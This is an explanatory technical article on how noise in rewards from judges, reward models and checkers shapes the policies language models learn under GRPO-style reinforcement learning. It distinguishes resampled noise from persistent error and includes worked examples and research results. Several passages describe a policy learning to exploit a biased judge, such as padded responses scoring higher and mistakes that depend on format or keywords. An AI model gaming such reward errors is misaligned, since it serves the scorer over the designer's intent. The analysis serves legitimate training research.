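# How approximation noise in computed rewards affects the policies language models learn

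## What is a computed reward, and where does its error come from?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses to a prompt, some procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and a training algorithm changes the model's parameters to make responses like the high-reward ones more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning after a model has learned to predict text, for example to make it follow instructions or solve mathematics problems.

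The *computed reward* is the number that training uses. It equals the *true reward*, which is the reward the designer intends, plus some error. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT, people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. For mathematics and code, a program can often compare the answer with a key or run tests. Essays and medical advice can't be checked this way, so developers often prompt another language model to judge them. Almost none of these procedures returns exactly the true reward. The error's effect on the trained model depends a good deal on whether the error changes when the same response is scored again.

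### The training loop

The model in training is a *policy*, written π, which assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes one round of training in four steps. The trainer samples a group of n responses to one prompt, scores each of them, compares the scores within the group to compute *advantages*, and updates the parameters to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. This is a simplified form of reinforcement learning, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A robot's action changes the situation it faces next, but a response usually ends the episode, so the whole response counts as one action with one score.

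The last of the four steps rests on an identity that goes by the name REINFORCE. If R(x, y) is the reward, the gradient of the average reward with respect to the model's parameters is

∇ E[R(x, y)] = E[ (R(x, y) − b(x)) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The factor ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes response y more likely. The bracket in front of it sets the size and sign of the step. The term b(x) is a *baseline*, which can be any number that does not depend on the response. Subtracting it does not change the expected gradient, because the probabilities of all responses sum to one and so the average of ∇ log π(y | x) is zero, but it does reduce the scatter of the gradient's estimates. If every reward lies between 7 and 9 and there is no baseline, every sampled response is pushed strongly towards higher probability, and the small differences that show which responses are better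 are hard to detect. There are too many possible responses to compute the expectation exactly, so trainers estimate the gradient by averaging over a sample, and this estimate would be noisy even with a perfect reward.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes its baseline from the group. For response i out of n, with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

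where std is the standard deviation within the group. An example in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a study of judges as a source of training rewards, has eight responses: six with a reward of 0.8, one with 0.6 and one with 0. The mean is 0.675 and the standard deviation about 0.26. The six good responses each get an advantage of about +0.47, the seventh gets −0.28 and the last −2.56. A reward of 0.6 counts against a response here because its neighbours did better. In a weaker group the same 0.6 would have counted in its favour.

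Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), that keeps the subtraction and drops the division:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)

In the example the advantages become +0.125, −0.075 and −0.675. Dr. GRPO also removes the GRPO objective's division by response length. The argument for both changes is that neither division appears when one derives the gradient of the average reward, and that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail. Lambert sees a drawback in no longer dividing by the standard deviation, since a hard question that one sampled response happens to solve may deserve the extra weight. The group mean includes the response's own reward, so it is not quite a legitimate baseline, but this is harmless because multiplying the Dr.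 GRPO advantage by n/(n − 1) gives exactly the advantage one would get by averaging only the other responses' rewards.

Many trainers add one more term. A *KL penalty* discourages the policy from moving far from the *reference policy* π₀, the model as it stood before this training, so that the goal becomes to maximize

E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over responses written by the policy π. It is zero when π matches the reference policy π₀, and it grows as π puts more probability on responses that were rare under π₀. The weight β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04 with 64 responses per question, and put the penalty directly into the training loss to keep it out of the advantages. The penalty is needed largely because of reward error, since a reward model learns from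 responses like those the reference policy writes and can be wrong about others. Liu and colleagues set β to zero, reasoning that a rule-based checker of mathematical answers does not become less reliable when responses differ from the reference policy's.

### Three ways to estimate a reward

A judge produces its score as text, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At any sampling temperature above zero, it draws those tokens at random, so a second call on the same response can return a different score. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which the judge outputs a single True or False for a criterion and the response receives a fixed weight if the token is True. If the judge's probability of True is 0.7 and the weight is 1, a call gives a reward of 1 about 70% of the time and 0 otherwise, so the judge's *expected* score is 0.7. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective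 LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, describe the mean of several calls as a Monte Carlo estimate of that expectation, meaning an estimate made by averaging random draws. Averaging more calls tends to bring the mean closer to this judge's expected score, but it doesn't reduce the difference between that expected score and the true reward.

With an ensemble of reward models, the randomness arises earlier, in the training data and the training run. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, treat a reward model as an estimate of a hidden utility from a finite number of noisy comparisons. The usual assumption is that people prefer response y to response y′ with probability 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))), and training looks for the function r that makes the recorded choices most likely. Another sample of comparisons, or another random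 starting point for the network, would have produced a somewhat different r. Once trained, though, a reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so calling it again adds no information. Averaging several models approximates the average score from all the models that the same recipe could have produced. This takes extra compute to train and run more models, and it averages out the errors peculiar to each model but not those they share. *CyclicJudge* (2026) derives a similar formula for panels of judges, in which the judge-bias term falls only as the number of judges rises and reaches zero when the whole pool has voted. The formula measures each judge's offset from the pool's average, so it leaves out any mistake common to the entire pool.

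The third estimator is used to assign credit within a response. In the basic form of GRPO, the reward arrives once, at the end, and every token in the response receives the same advantage, including the tokens of a bad step in a good solution. An *attribution* instead divides the total score among the parts of a response. The best-known rule is the *Shapley value*, a part's average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the parts can be added. Suppose a response has two parts and scores 0.2 with only the first, 0.4 with only the second, 1 with both and 0 with neither. The first part contributes 0.2 if it is added first and 0.6 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.4, and the second part's is 0.6. With twenty parts there are over a million subsets, or *coalitions*, to score and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so in practice one samples some orders at random and averages the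 contributions along them. In the two-part example, a single sampled order credits the first part with either 0.2 or 0.6, although its exact value is 0.4. Sampling more orders brings the average closer to the exact Shapley value for the scoring function, but does not correct errors in that function. If the function overrates a confident tone, even the exact Shapley value will give confident sentences too much credit.

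### Resampled noise and persistent error

All three cases fit one model. Write r(y) for the true reward of a response and r̂ₖ(y) for the score on the k-th evaluation. Then

r̂ₖ(y) = r(y) + d(y) + eₖ(y)

The last term, eₖ(y), is *resampled noise*. It comes out differently at every evaluation and averages to zero for each response. The middle term, d(y), is *persistent error*, which returns whenever the same response, or the same kind of response, comes up for scoring. Three variances describe the sizes of the terms. Across responses to a prompt, the true reward varies with variance s² and the persistent error with variance τ², while a single evaluation adds noise of variance σ². If the trainer scores each response m times, independently, and uses the mean, the variance of the total error is

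τ² + σ²/m

With σ² = 1 and τ² = 0.25, the error variance is 1.25 with one call, 0.5 with four and about 0.31 with sixteen, and it stays above 0.25 however many calls are made.

The table below illustrates this with invented scores. A judge that is biased toward longer responses scores each of three responses to one prompt four times, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Response | True reward | Persistent error | Call 1 | Call 2 | Call 3 | Call 4 | Mean of calls |
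|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, short and sound | 8 | −1 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7.25 |
| B, average | 6 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5.75 |
| C, long and padded | 5 | +3 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8.00 |

The variation in scores within each row is the resampled noise. A's scores vary between 6 and 8 around an expected score of 7, which is the true reward of 8 minus the persistent error of 1. The persistent error is visible only when the scores are compared with the true rewards in the second column, which nobody has in real training. Without that column, you couldn't tell from C's four scores of 7, 9, 8 and 8 that its true reward is 5.

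The first call alone correctly ranks A highest, but only by chance. The second ranks C first and A last. The mean of all four calls ranks C highest, although it is the worst of the three responses. Averaging more calls would not fix this, because the expected scores are 7 for A, 6 for B and 8 for C. With the true rewards, the Dr. GRPO advantages would be about +1.67 for A, −0.33 for B and −1.33 for C. With the averaged scores, they are +0.25, −1.25 and +1.00, so the update would make C, the padded response, more likely.

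A persistent error does no harm in this loop if it is the same for every response to a prompt. If the judge scored every response two points too high, the group mean would also rise by two and the advantages would not change. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public-sector tasks, one judge model's average faithfulness score was 0.898 and another's was 0.823 on the same outputs. To the extent that such a gap is uniform, it cancels. Only the part of τ² that differs between responses in the same group matters.

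*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that repeated scoring reduces error only down to a floor. The study had two models grade their own solutions to mathematics, coding and puzzle problems with known answers. For each pair of one right and one wrong solution, it estimated p, the probability that the wrong one scores at least as high. This error rate is the sum of p² (squared bias) and p(1 − p) (variance). Averaging more calls pushes p towards 0 if the judge's expected scores put the pair in the right order, and towards 1 if they put it in the wrong order, as with A and C in the table. The variance vanishes in both cases, but in the second the error remains. In the experiments, variance generally kept falling as the grading budget grew, while bias fell at first and then levelled off. By the study's extrapolation,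 bias would eventually make up 91% to 99% of the ranking error. The exact share is uncertain, both because it is extrapolated and because the models were judging their own work, but the levelling off is what the formula τ² + σ²/m predicts.

Whether an error counts as noise or as persistent error depends on the scoring procedure as well as on the scorer. Lambert notes that judges are commonly run at temperature zero to reduce random variation, and *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) queried its training judge at 0.1 for the same reason. This does shrink σ². In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), the spread of a judge's repeated scores fell from 1.01 at temperature 1 to 0.07 at temperature 0. But a judge at temperature zero returns one particular score, which need not equal its expected score, and the difference recurs on every call, so part of the noise becomes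 persistent error. Reusing a judge's first score has the same effect, as does estimating attributions from one fixed set of orders. Conversely, if a different, randomly chosen member of a panel scores each response, each judge's personal offset becomes noise that more evaluations can average away.

A policy rarely writes the same long response twice, so an error does more harm when it affects a whole kind of response than when it is tied to one wording. If the judge adds three points for padding, every padded response to every prompt gets roughly the same bonus, and the update pushes in the same direction each time. An error that was fixed for each exact wording but otherwise haphazard would look much more like noise over a long run, even though rescoring a response would repeat the error and so never expose it.

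### Checkers that only accept or reject

Many rewards are binary: 1 if a checker accepts the response and 0 if not. Two rates describe such a checker's mistakes. The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong responses that it accepts, and the *false-negative rate* is the share of right responses that it rejects. *Youden's J* combines them:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a coin flip. A checker that accepts everything also has a J of 0, because its false-positive rate is 1. A negative J means the checker is more likely to accept a wrong response than a right one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives error rates for two checkers on the same set of competition mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J is about 0.90. A language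 model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J is about 0.50.

J is the difference between the average reward for a right response, which is 1 minus the false-negative rate, and the average reward for a wrong one, which is the false-positive rate. With a perfect checker, J would be 1. This fits the additive model with a small adjustment, which is that even purely random mistakes by the checker produce a persistent error. They make the expected score a little too low for every right response and a little too high for every wrong one. This compresses the scale by the factor J, but right responses still score higher on average.

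Two checkers with the same false-positive rate, say 10%, can make very different kinds of error. A judge sampled at temperature 1 might accept any wrong answer with probability 0.1 on each call, while a flawed test suite might always accept one particular tenth of the wrong answers and always reject the others. Among wrong answers, the variance of the reward is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in both cases, but all of it is resampled noise for the judge and all of it is persistent for the test suite. Calling the judge twenty times would therefore separate right from wrong answers quite well, whereas rerunning the test suite would return the same verdict each time. Gupta and Joshi mention a string-matching checker that rejects "0.5" because the key reads "1/2", an error it will repeat on every run.

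The literature on noisy checkers also separates random from systematic error, which is easy to confuse with the distinction between resampled and persistent error. Gupta and Joshi call an error *random* if, given whether the response is right or wrong, it is independent of everything else about the prompt and response. They call it *systematic* if it depends on some property such as format or a keyword. Suppose an experimenter flips a coin once for each response, corrupts the reward accordingly and saves the result. This error is random but persistent, because scoring the response again returns the saved value. If a judge accepts half of all answers that open with a stock phrase, with a fresh half chosen on each call, its error is systematic but includes much resampled noise. The split between resampled and persistent error determines whether extra calls can help, while the split between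 random and systematic error affects whether a policy could learn to trigger the mistake.

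## Does zero-mean noise change which policy is learned?

Resampled zero-mean noise changes neither the average update nor the policy that maximizes the training objective, but it makes individual updates vary more. Because each update starts from the policy that earlier ones produced, a run of limited length can end with a different policy. The result for the average update can be proved with a little algebra, but much of the evidence on finite runs comes from small artificial problems that only partly resemble language-model training.

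### The average update

Take a response y with score r̂(y) = r(y) + e(y), leaving out persistent error for the moment, and write g(y) for ∇ log π(y | x). The REINFORCE estimate from this response is (r̂(y) − b) · g(y), and the noise contributes e(y) · g(y) to it. For a given response, g(y) is a fixed vector and the noise averages to zero, so

E[e(y) · g(y)] = E[ E[e(y) | y] · g(y) ] = 0

The noise drops out of the expected gradient, whatever its size or shape, as long as it averages to zero for each response separately. A judge that scores long responses too high and short ones too low doesn't meet this condition, even if its errors cancel over all responses.

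The added variance follows in the same way. Sum the variances of all the gradient's coordinates. The cross term between the true reward and the noise vanishes, which leaves E[e(y)² ‖g(y)‖²]. If the noise has variance σ² for every response, and the trainer averages over n responses with m independent calls each, the noise adds

σ² · G / (n · m), where G = E‖g(y)‖²

A baseline equal to the mean score of the other responses in the group keeps the gradient unbiased, because those scores are independent of the response being scored. Noise in the baseline multiplies the added variance by n/(n − 1) for a group of n responses, an increase of about 14% for a group of eight. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, makes the proof invalid because the divisor depends on the same noisy scores.

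If the length of g(y) is unrelated to the reward, sampling responses contributes roughly s² · G / n to the gradient's variance even when the rewards are exact. So if the judge's noise variance equals the variance of the true rewards, the noise roughly doubles the gradient's variance with one call per response and raises it by about a quarter with four calls.

A bound from optimization theory, which Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, quote, puts a price on the extra variance. For a step of size α on an objective J whose gradient changes at a rate of at most L, the expected improvement is at least

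(α − Lα²/2) · ‖∇J‖² − (Lα²/2) · V

where V is the variance of the gradient estimate. For small steps the gain grows with α and the loss with α², so a small enough step still improves the policy on average. With the best choice of α, the guaranteed improvement is ‖∇J‖⁴ / (2L(‖∇J‖² + V)). When V is much larger than ‖∇J‖², doubling it halves the guaranteed progress per step. On this account, noise only slows learning.

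Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove a more general version for tasks with many steps and a reward at each. Their subject is agents that train inside a learned simulation of their environment. Take n independent rollouts (complete attempts at the task) of H steps each, put fresh zero-mean noise of variance σ² on every reward, and discount later rewards by a factor γ per step. The REINFORCE gradient stays unbiased, and the noise adds a variance of at most

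σ² · H · W² / (n · (1 − γ)²)

where W² is the expected value of the largest ‖∇ log π‖² along a rollout. A response that gets a single score is the case H = 1 and γ = 0, for which the bound becomes σ²G/n, the formula above with one call.

Their companion result covers a reward with a bias d that is a fixed function of the situation and the action. The expected gradient is then the true gradient plus ∇E[d], and the mean squared error of the estimate is

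V₁/n + ‖∇E[d]‖²

where V₁ is the variance of the estimate from one rollout. More rollouts shrink V₁/n and leave ‖∇E[d]‖² as it is. The harm comes from the gradient of the average bias, which is zero for a uniform offset but not for a bonus for padding. Both results are theorems, and the main experiments of Timor and colleagues test other parts of the paper. The errors of a learned reward model fall under the bias result, and the resampled noise of a judge falls under the noise result.

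### A pair of responses

Suppose response A deserves a score of 0.6 and response B 0.5, and the judge's noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the judge scores each response once, the difference between the scores has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2 ≈ 0.42, so B outscores A about 41% of the time. Averaging nine scores for each response reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 0.14, but B still outscores A about 24% of the time.

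This is a poor way to rank two responses. But if the two form a Dr. GRPO group, A's advantage is half the difference in scores. It averages +0.05, and B's averages −0.05, whether the trainer calls the judge once or nine times, so the expected update favours the better response in both cases.

Training also averages out some of the noise across updates. If this pair came up in nine updates with one call per response each time, the sum of A's advantages would be negative 24% of the time, the same as for one update with nine calls. Over 100 updates, it would be negative about 1% of the time. These figures assume that the policy hardly changes between updates and that the same pair recurs exactly. In practice, the averaging happens over similar responses whose gradients point in similar directions.

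If the judge also consistently overrates B by 0.2, extra calls make the wrong ranking more likely. B then wins 59% of the time with one call each and 76% with nine.

### The policy that maximizes the objective

With a KL penalty, the best policy has a closed form. Let r̄(y) be the expected computed reward, which is the true reward plus any persistent error. Training maximizes

Σ π(y) · r̄(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

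where the sums run over all responses. Define

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r̄(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for r̄(y) and substituting it into the objective turns the objective into β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal, so the maximum is at π = π*. The noise has already averaged out of r̄(y), and σ appears nowhere in the answer.

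Persistent error does appear in the optimal policy, as a factor of exp(d(y)/β). Suppose β = 0.04, as in *DeepSeekMath*, and the reference policy produces A and B equally often. Without persistent error, the optimal policy produces A exp(0.1/0.04) ≈ 12 times as often as B. With a persistent error of +0.2 for B, it produces B about 12 times as often as A. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all the probability on whichever responses have the highest expected score, which also doesn't depend on σ.

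The formula averages the scores before exponentiating, and reversing that order changes the result. Suppose a method weighted each sampled response by exp(r̂(y)/β), using a single noisy score. With Gaussian noise, the average weight would equal the weight given by an exact score of r̄(y) + σ²/(2β), so the noise adds a bonus of σ²/(2β) to the score. This bonus cancels if all responses are equally noisy, but otherwise it favours responses with noisier scores. With σ = 0.3 for B, no noise for A and β = 0.5, B's bonus is 0.09, nearly the whole gap between their mean scores.

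### Why a finite run can end elsewhere

The gradient is unbiased for the current policy, but the current policy depends on the noise in earlier updates. Much of the theory uses a *bandit*, a problem with a fixed set of actions where each episode is a single choice followed by a reward. A softmax policy gives each action a parameter θ(a) and a probability proportional to exp(θ(a)). With two actions, the expected gradient on the better action's parameter is π(1 − π)Δ, where π is that action's probability and Δ is the gap in reward. The gradient is 0.25Δ at π = 0.5 but about 0.02Δ at π = 0.02, roughly a thirteenth as large. If a run of unlucky scores makes the better action rare, the policy therefore takes a long time to recover.

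Chung and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two actions whose rewards are always 1 and 0. They use *natural policy gradient*, a variant in which drawing a rarer action produces a larger update. With a fixed baseline of −1, both actions have positive advantages, so each update reinforces whichever action the policy just drew. The expected change favours the better action by the same amount at every step, but in 100 runs of 200 steps, the share ending on the worse action rose from 5% to 14% to 22% as the step size grew.

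Which policy is learned depends on more than the variance of the gradient. In a bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, Chung and colleagues compared two baselines that give gradients of equal variance, one half a point below the variance-minimizing baseline and the other half a point above it. Some runs with the low baseline settled on the 0.7 action, while every run with the high one found the best action. They also prove that the variance-minimizing baseline can lead to the wrong action where a noisier baseline succeeds with certainty. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) similarly finds that subtracting the policy's average reward makes natural gradient converge because it makes the updates less aggressive, even though their variance stays unbounded.

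In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) study when such a mistake can be permanent. They define the *committal rate* as how fast an action's probability approaches 1 if the policy draws that action at every step. Under natural gradient, the probability of drawing any other action shrinks exponentially. These probabilities have a finite sum, so there is a positive chance that the policy never draws a different action again. Under the plain softmax gradient, they shrink only like 1/t, where t is the number of steps. The sum of 1/t is infinite, so the policy is certain to draw a different action eventually.

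This reverses the ranking under exact gradients, where natural gradient is much faster. An exact natural-gradient step with step size η multiplies each action's probability by exp(η · r(a)), which gives the KL-regularized optimum with the current policy as reference and β = 1/η. A sampled step replaces r(a) in the exponent with a crude estimate, which is r(a)/π(a) for the sampled action and zero for the others.

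Mei and colleagues note that people often interpret PPO, which GRPO is based on, as a form of natural gradient. Their remedy is to run training several times and keep the best result. If 22% of runs fail, three independent runs would all fail about 1% of the time, but choosing the best run requires a trustworthy evaluation.

The rewards in these failure cases are exact, and the randomness comes from which action the policy samples. Comparing responses within a group should prevent the failure with the −1 baseline, because with exact scores a below-average response gets a negative advantage. Judge noise partly undoes that protection, and in the example above B gets a positive advantage 41% of the time.

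### With noisy rewards

In *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) allow the rewards themselves to be noisy. They prove that the plain softmax gradient with a small constant step size still converges to the best action with probability 1, and that its expected shortfall in reward after t updates shrinks like 1/t. This happens because the updates become small when the policy puts nearly all its probability on one action, so the noise in them shrinks along with the gradient.

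The guarantee allows long delays. In simulations with ten actions, mean rewards between 0 and 1, and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, Mei and colleagues started the best action at a probability of 2% or 3%. The policy found it, but only after long plateaus. Mei and colleagues also prove that in some problems the number of steps in the plateau is inversely proportional to the best action's initial probability.

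*Small steps no more* (2025) extends the guarantee to any constant step size, but the guarantee is about the limit, and the paper's simulations show that a long finite run can still fall well short of it. The simulations used four actions with mean rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. At step sizes of 1 and 10, all ten runs converged quickly. At 100, one run in ten was still far from the best action after a million steps, and at 1,000, three in ten were.

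A bandit policy, like a language model in training, takes an action and receives a score for it. But each action in these bandits has its own parameter, whereas updating a language model after one response changes the probabilities of many others, including responses to other prompts. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the any-step-size result to policies that share parameters through a linear function, under conditions on the features, but these policies are still much simpler than a transformer. Language-model trainers also take small steps and average over many responses and prompts, which should make accidental lock-in less likely. But a good response to a hard prompt may start at a probability far below 2%, and no training run lasts a million updates.

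Language models show some of the same behaviour. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and varied the group size, which is the number of responses per prompt. With small groups, the models improved quickly and then levelled off. With larger groups, they kept improving for longer, although groups of 2,048 did no better than groups of 512. Lower gradient variance is one explanation, but larger groups are also more likely to contain rare correct solutions, so the result can't be attributed to variance alone.

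On problems the model could already often solve, Cheng and colleagues found that training could quickly concentrate probability on a few responses and then stall. Combining a KL penalty with a bonus for varied output gave the best results on these problems but made training unstable on hard ones. The rewards were 0 or 1 with no added noise, so these runs don't measure the effect of a noisy judge.

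### Replacing noisy rewards with a learned estimate

In *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018) added zero-mean Gaussian noise to the reward at every time step in Atari games and simulated robots. On the game Breakout, a standard algorithm averaged 252 points without noise. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, it averaged 223, 114, 28 and 7. Random play scores about 2, so the highest noise level prevented nearly all learning within the length of the run.

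As a remedy, they train a second network to predict the expected reward from the situation, and use its prediction in place of the noisy reward. If situations recurred exactly and the estimate were a plain average of N earlier rewards, the variance of the reward would fall by a factor of N. At the highest noise level, the estimate brought the Breakout score back to 210 but hardly helped on Pong. Without any noise, using the estimate lowered performance by about 8% on average across the robot tasks.

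The Breakout collapse is a poor guide to how language models will behave, because a game adds fresh noise at every step. Over 100 steps, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 adds up to a standard deviation of 4, whereas a response scored only at the end receives the noise once. The remedy is easier to apply to language models, since a trainer could fit a reward model to a judge's noisy scores and pool information from many similar responses. But the fitted model would make its own mistakes, so the trainer would replace noise that varies each time a response is scored with errors that persist.

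## What do random false positives and false negatives do to training?

Random mistakes by a checker slow training, but the model still improves as long as the checker is more likely to accept a right response than a wrong one. The difference between those two probabilities is called Youden's J. When J is 0, the rewards carry no information about correctness, and when J is negative, training makes the model worse. With a KL penalty, noise also lowers the accuracy at which training settles, though in theory the drop is tiny with the small penalties in common use. These results assume that the probability of a mistake depends only on whether the response is right. Mistakes that depend on other features of the response can do far more damage.

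### Undoing known error rates

*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) shows how an agent that sees only corrupted rewards can recover the true ones on average. The error rates go in a *confusion matrix* C, whose entry in row j and column k is the probability of observing reward level k when the true level is j. If C has an inverse and R lists the true reward levels, the agent can replace each observed level k with the kth entry of C⁻¹R, called the *surrogate reward*. Averaged over the corruption, the surrogate reward equals the true reward.

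With rewards of 0 and 1, the matrix needs only the false-positive rate ρ₊ and the false-negative rate ρ₋, and the surrogate is

r̂ = (observed reward − ρ₊) / J, where J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋

Suppose the false positive rate ρ₊ is 0.2 and the false negative rate ρ₋ is 0.1, so that J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋ = 0.7. An accepted response gets a corrected reward of 0.8/0.7 ≈ 1.14, and a rejected one gets −0.2/0.7 ≈ −0.29. A right response then averages 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 ≈ 1, and a wrong one averages 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 ≈ 0, which are their true rewards.

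The surrogate increases variance. Its variance is ρ₋(1 − ρ₋)/J² for a right response and ρ₊(1 − ρ₊)/J² for a wrong one. The table shows the case where the checker flips right and wrong verdicts at the same rate.

| Flip rate | J | Surrogate if accepted | Surrogate if rejected | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.44 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.31 |
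| 40% | 0.2 | 3.00 | −2.00 | 6.00 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 5.50 | −4.50 | 24.75 |

True rewards of 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25 across responses, so at a 40% flip rate the noise variance is at least 24 times as large. But dividing by J magnifies signal and noise equally, so the surrogate holds the same information as the raw verdicts. With a suitably smaller step size, it would be no harder to learn from than the raw verdicts.

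Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action, still converges to the optimal values with surrogate rewards. Their upper bound on the number of samples grows as 1/det(C)². For binary rewards det(C) equals J, so at J = 0.2 the bound is 25 times the bound for exact rewards. In tests on five Atari games, surrogate rewards raised PPO's average score by 84.6% at a 10% error rate and by 80.8% at a 30% error rate. In some tests, agents trained on surrogate rewards did better than agents trained on the true rewards, which Wang and colleagues tentatively attribute to extra exploration. They also suggest mixing the surrogate with the observed reward, which reduces variance but adds some bias.

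When the error rates are unknown, the method estimates them by comparing repeated observations of the same reward. This works only if the noise is resampled each time the reward is observed, since a checker that repeats its mistakes would appear to make none.

Some real checkers have a J close to zero. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured the share of wrong responses that three kinds of checker reject. Public tests for code rejected 82–91%, constraint checks for logic puzzles 35–56%, and a language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems only 9–13%. J can't exceed this share, so it is at most 0.13 for the self-checking model. If such a model rejected 10% of wrong answers and no right ones, the surrogate reward would be 1 for an accepted response and −9 for a rejected one, so the rare rejections would dominate the update.

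### The advantage gap under GRPO

A trainer who ignores the errors and feeds the raw verdicts to GRPO gets a weaker signal. Let p be the policy's probability of answering a given prompt correctly. The checker accepts a share

q = ρ₊ + J · p

of the responses, so the noisy reward has mean q and standard deviation σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)). A right response earns 1 − ρ₋ on average and a wrong one ρ₊. GRPO subtracts q from both and divides by σ(p), which gives

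E[advantage | right] − E[advantage | wrong] = J / σ(p)

Rad and colleagues derive this gap and turn it into an equation for how accuracy changes. They ignore the randomness of sampling, so σ(p) is the exact standard deviation, which a real group of eight responses only estimates. As in the two-action bandit, an average update raises the log odds of a right response in proportion to p(1 − p) times the gap. A small change in log odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. With step size η, therefore,

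dp/dt = η · [p(1 − p)]² · J / σ(p)

Every factor except J is positive when p is strictly between 0 and 1, so accuracy rises towards 1 if J is positive, drifts without direction if J is zero, and falls towards 0 if J is negative. When there are several right and several wrong ways to answer, the equation gains a positive factor for how concentrated the policy is among the right answers and among the wrong ones, but the sign of J still sets the direction. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate", because for any positive J accuracy ends up where it would with a perfect checker.

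Random errors slow learning more on hard prompts than on prompts the model solves half the time. If the checker flips 20% of verdicts each way, J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) is 0.6. When half the responses are correct (p = 0.5), the gap in advantage between correct and incorrect responses shrinks from 2 to 1.2, so learning runs at 60% of its noise-free speed. At p = 0.05, the gap shrinks from about 4.6 to 1.4, and learning runs at 31% of that speed. A perfect checker gives rare successes a large advantage because rewards that are nearly all 0 have a small standard deviation. With 20% flips, false positives raise the standard deviation, and only about one in six accepted responses is correct at p = 0.05. Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb, that a checker with J = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps, is therefore too optimistic for hard prompts.

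False negatives also slow the final approach to full accuracy. As accuracy p nears 1, a checker that never rejects correct responses gives almost identical rewards, so their standard deviation σ(p) shrinks and the few failures get very negative advantages. The remaining error then falls like 1/t² in the number of steps t. With any false negatives, σ(p) stays above a floor and the error falls only like 1/t. Cutting the remaining error tenfold takes about three times as many steps without false negatives and ten times as many with them.

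### Training on code with flipped test results

Rad and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, to write Python programs for 10,239 problems. They ran unit tests on each program and flipped the results at chosen rates. They did five runs per setting, each with 1,410 updates, groups of eight responses and no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

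| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the sign of J, but the speed fits the equation less well. The equation makes speed proportional to the size of J, yet a J of −0.1 destroyed nearly all the model's ability in the time that a J of +0.3 took to add two or three points. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models may write longer responses, which score zero when they hit the length limit, and that these extra false negatives lower J further.

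The runs don't show whether training with noisy rewards eventually reaches the same performance as training without noise. All the settings with positive J were improving, but after 1,410 updates the noisy ones were still 2 to 6 points behind. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about what longer training would do.

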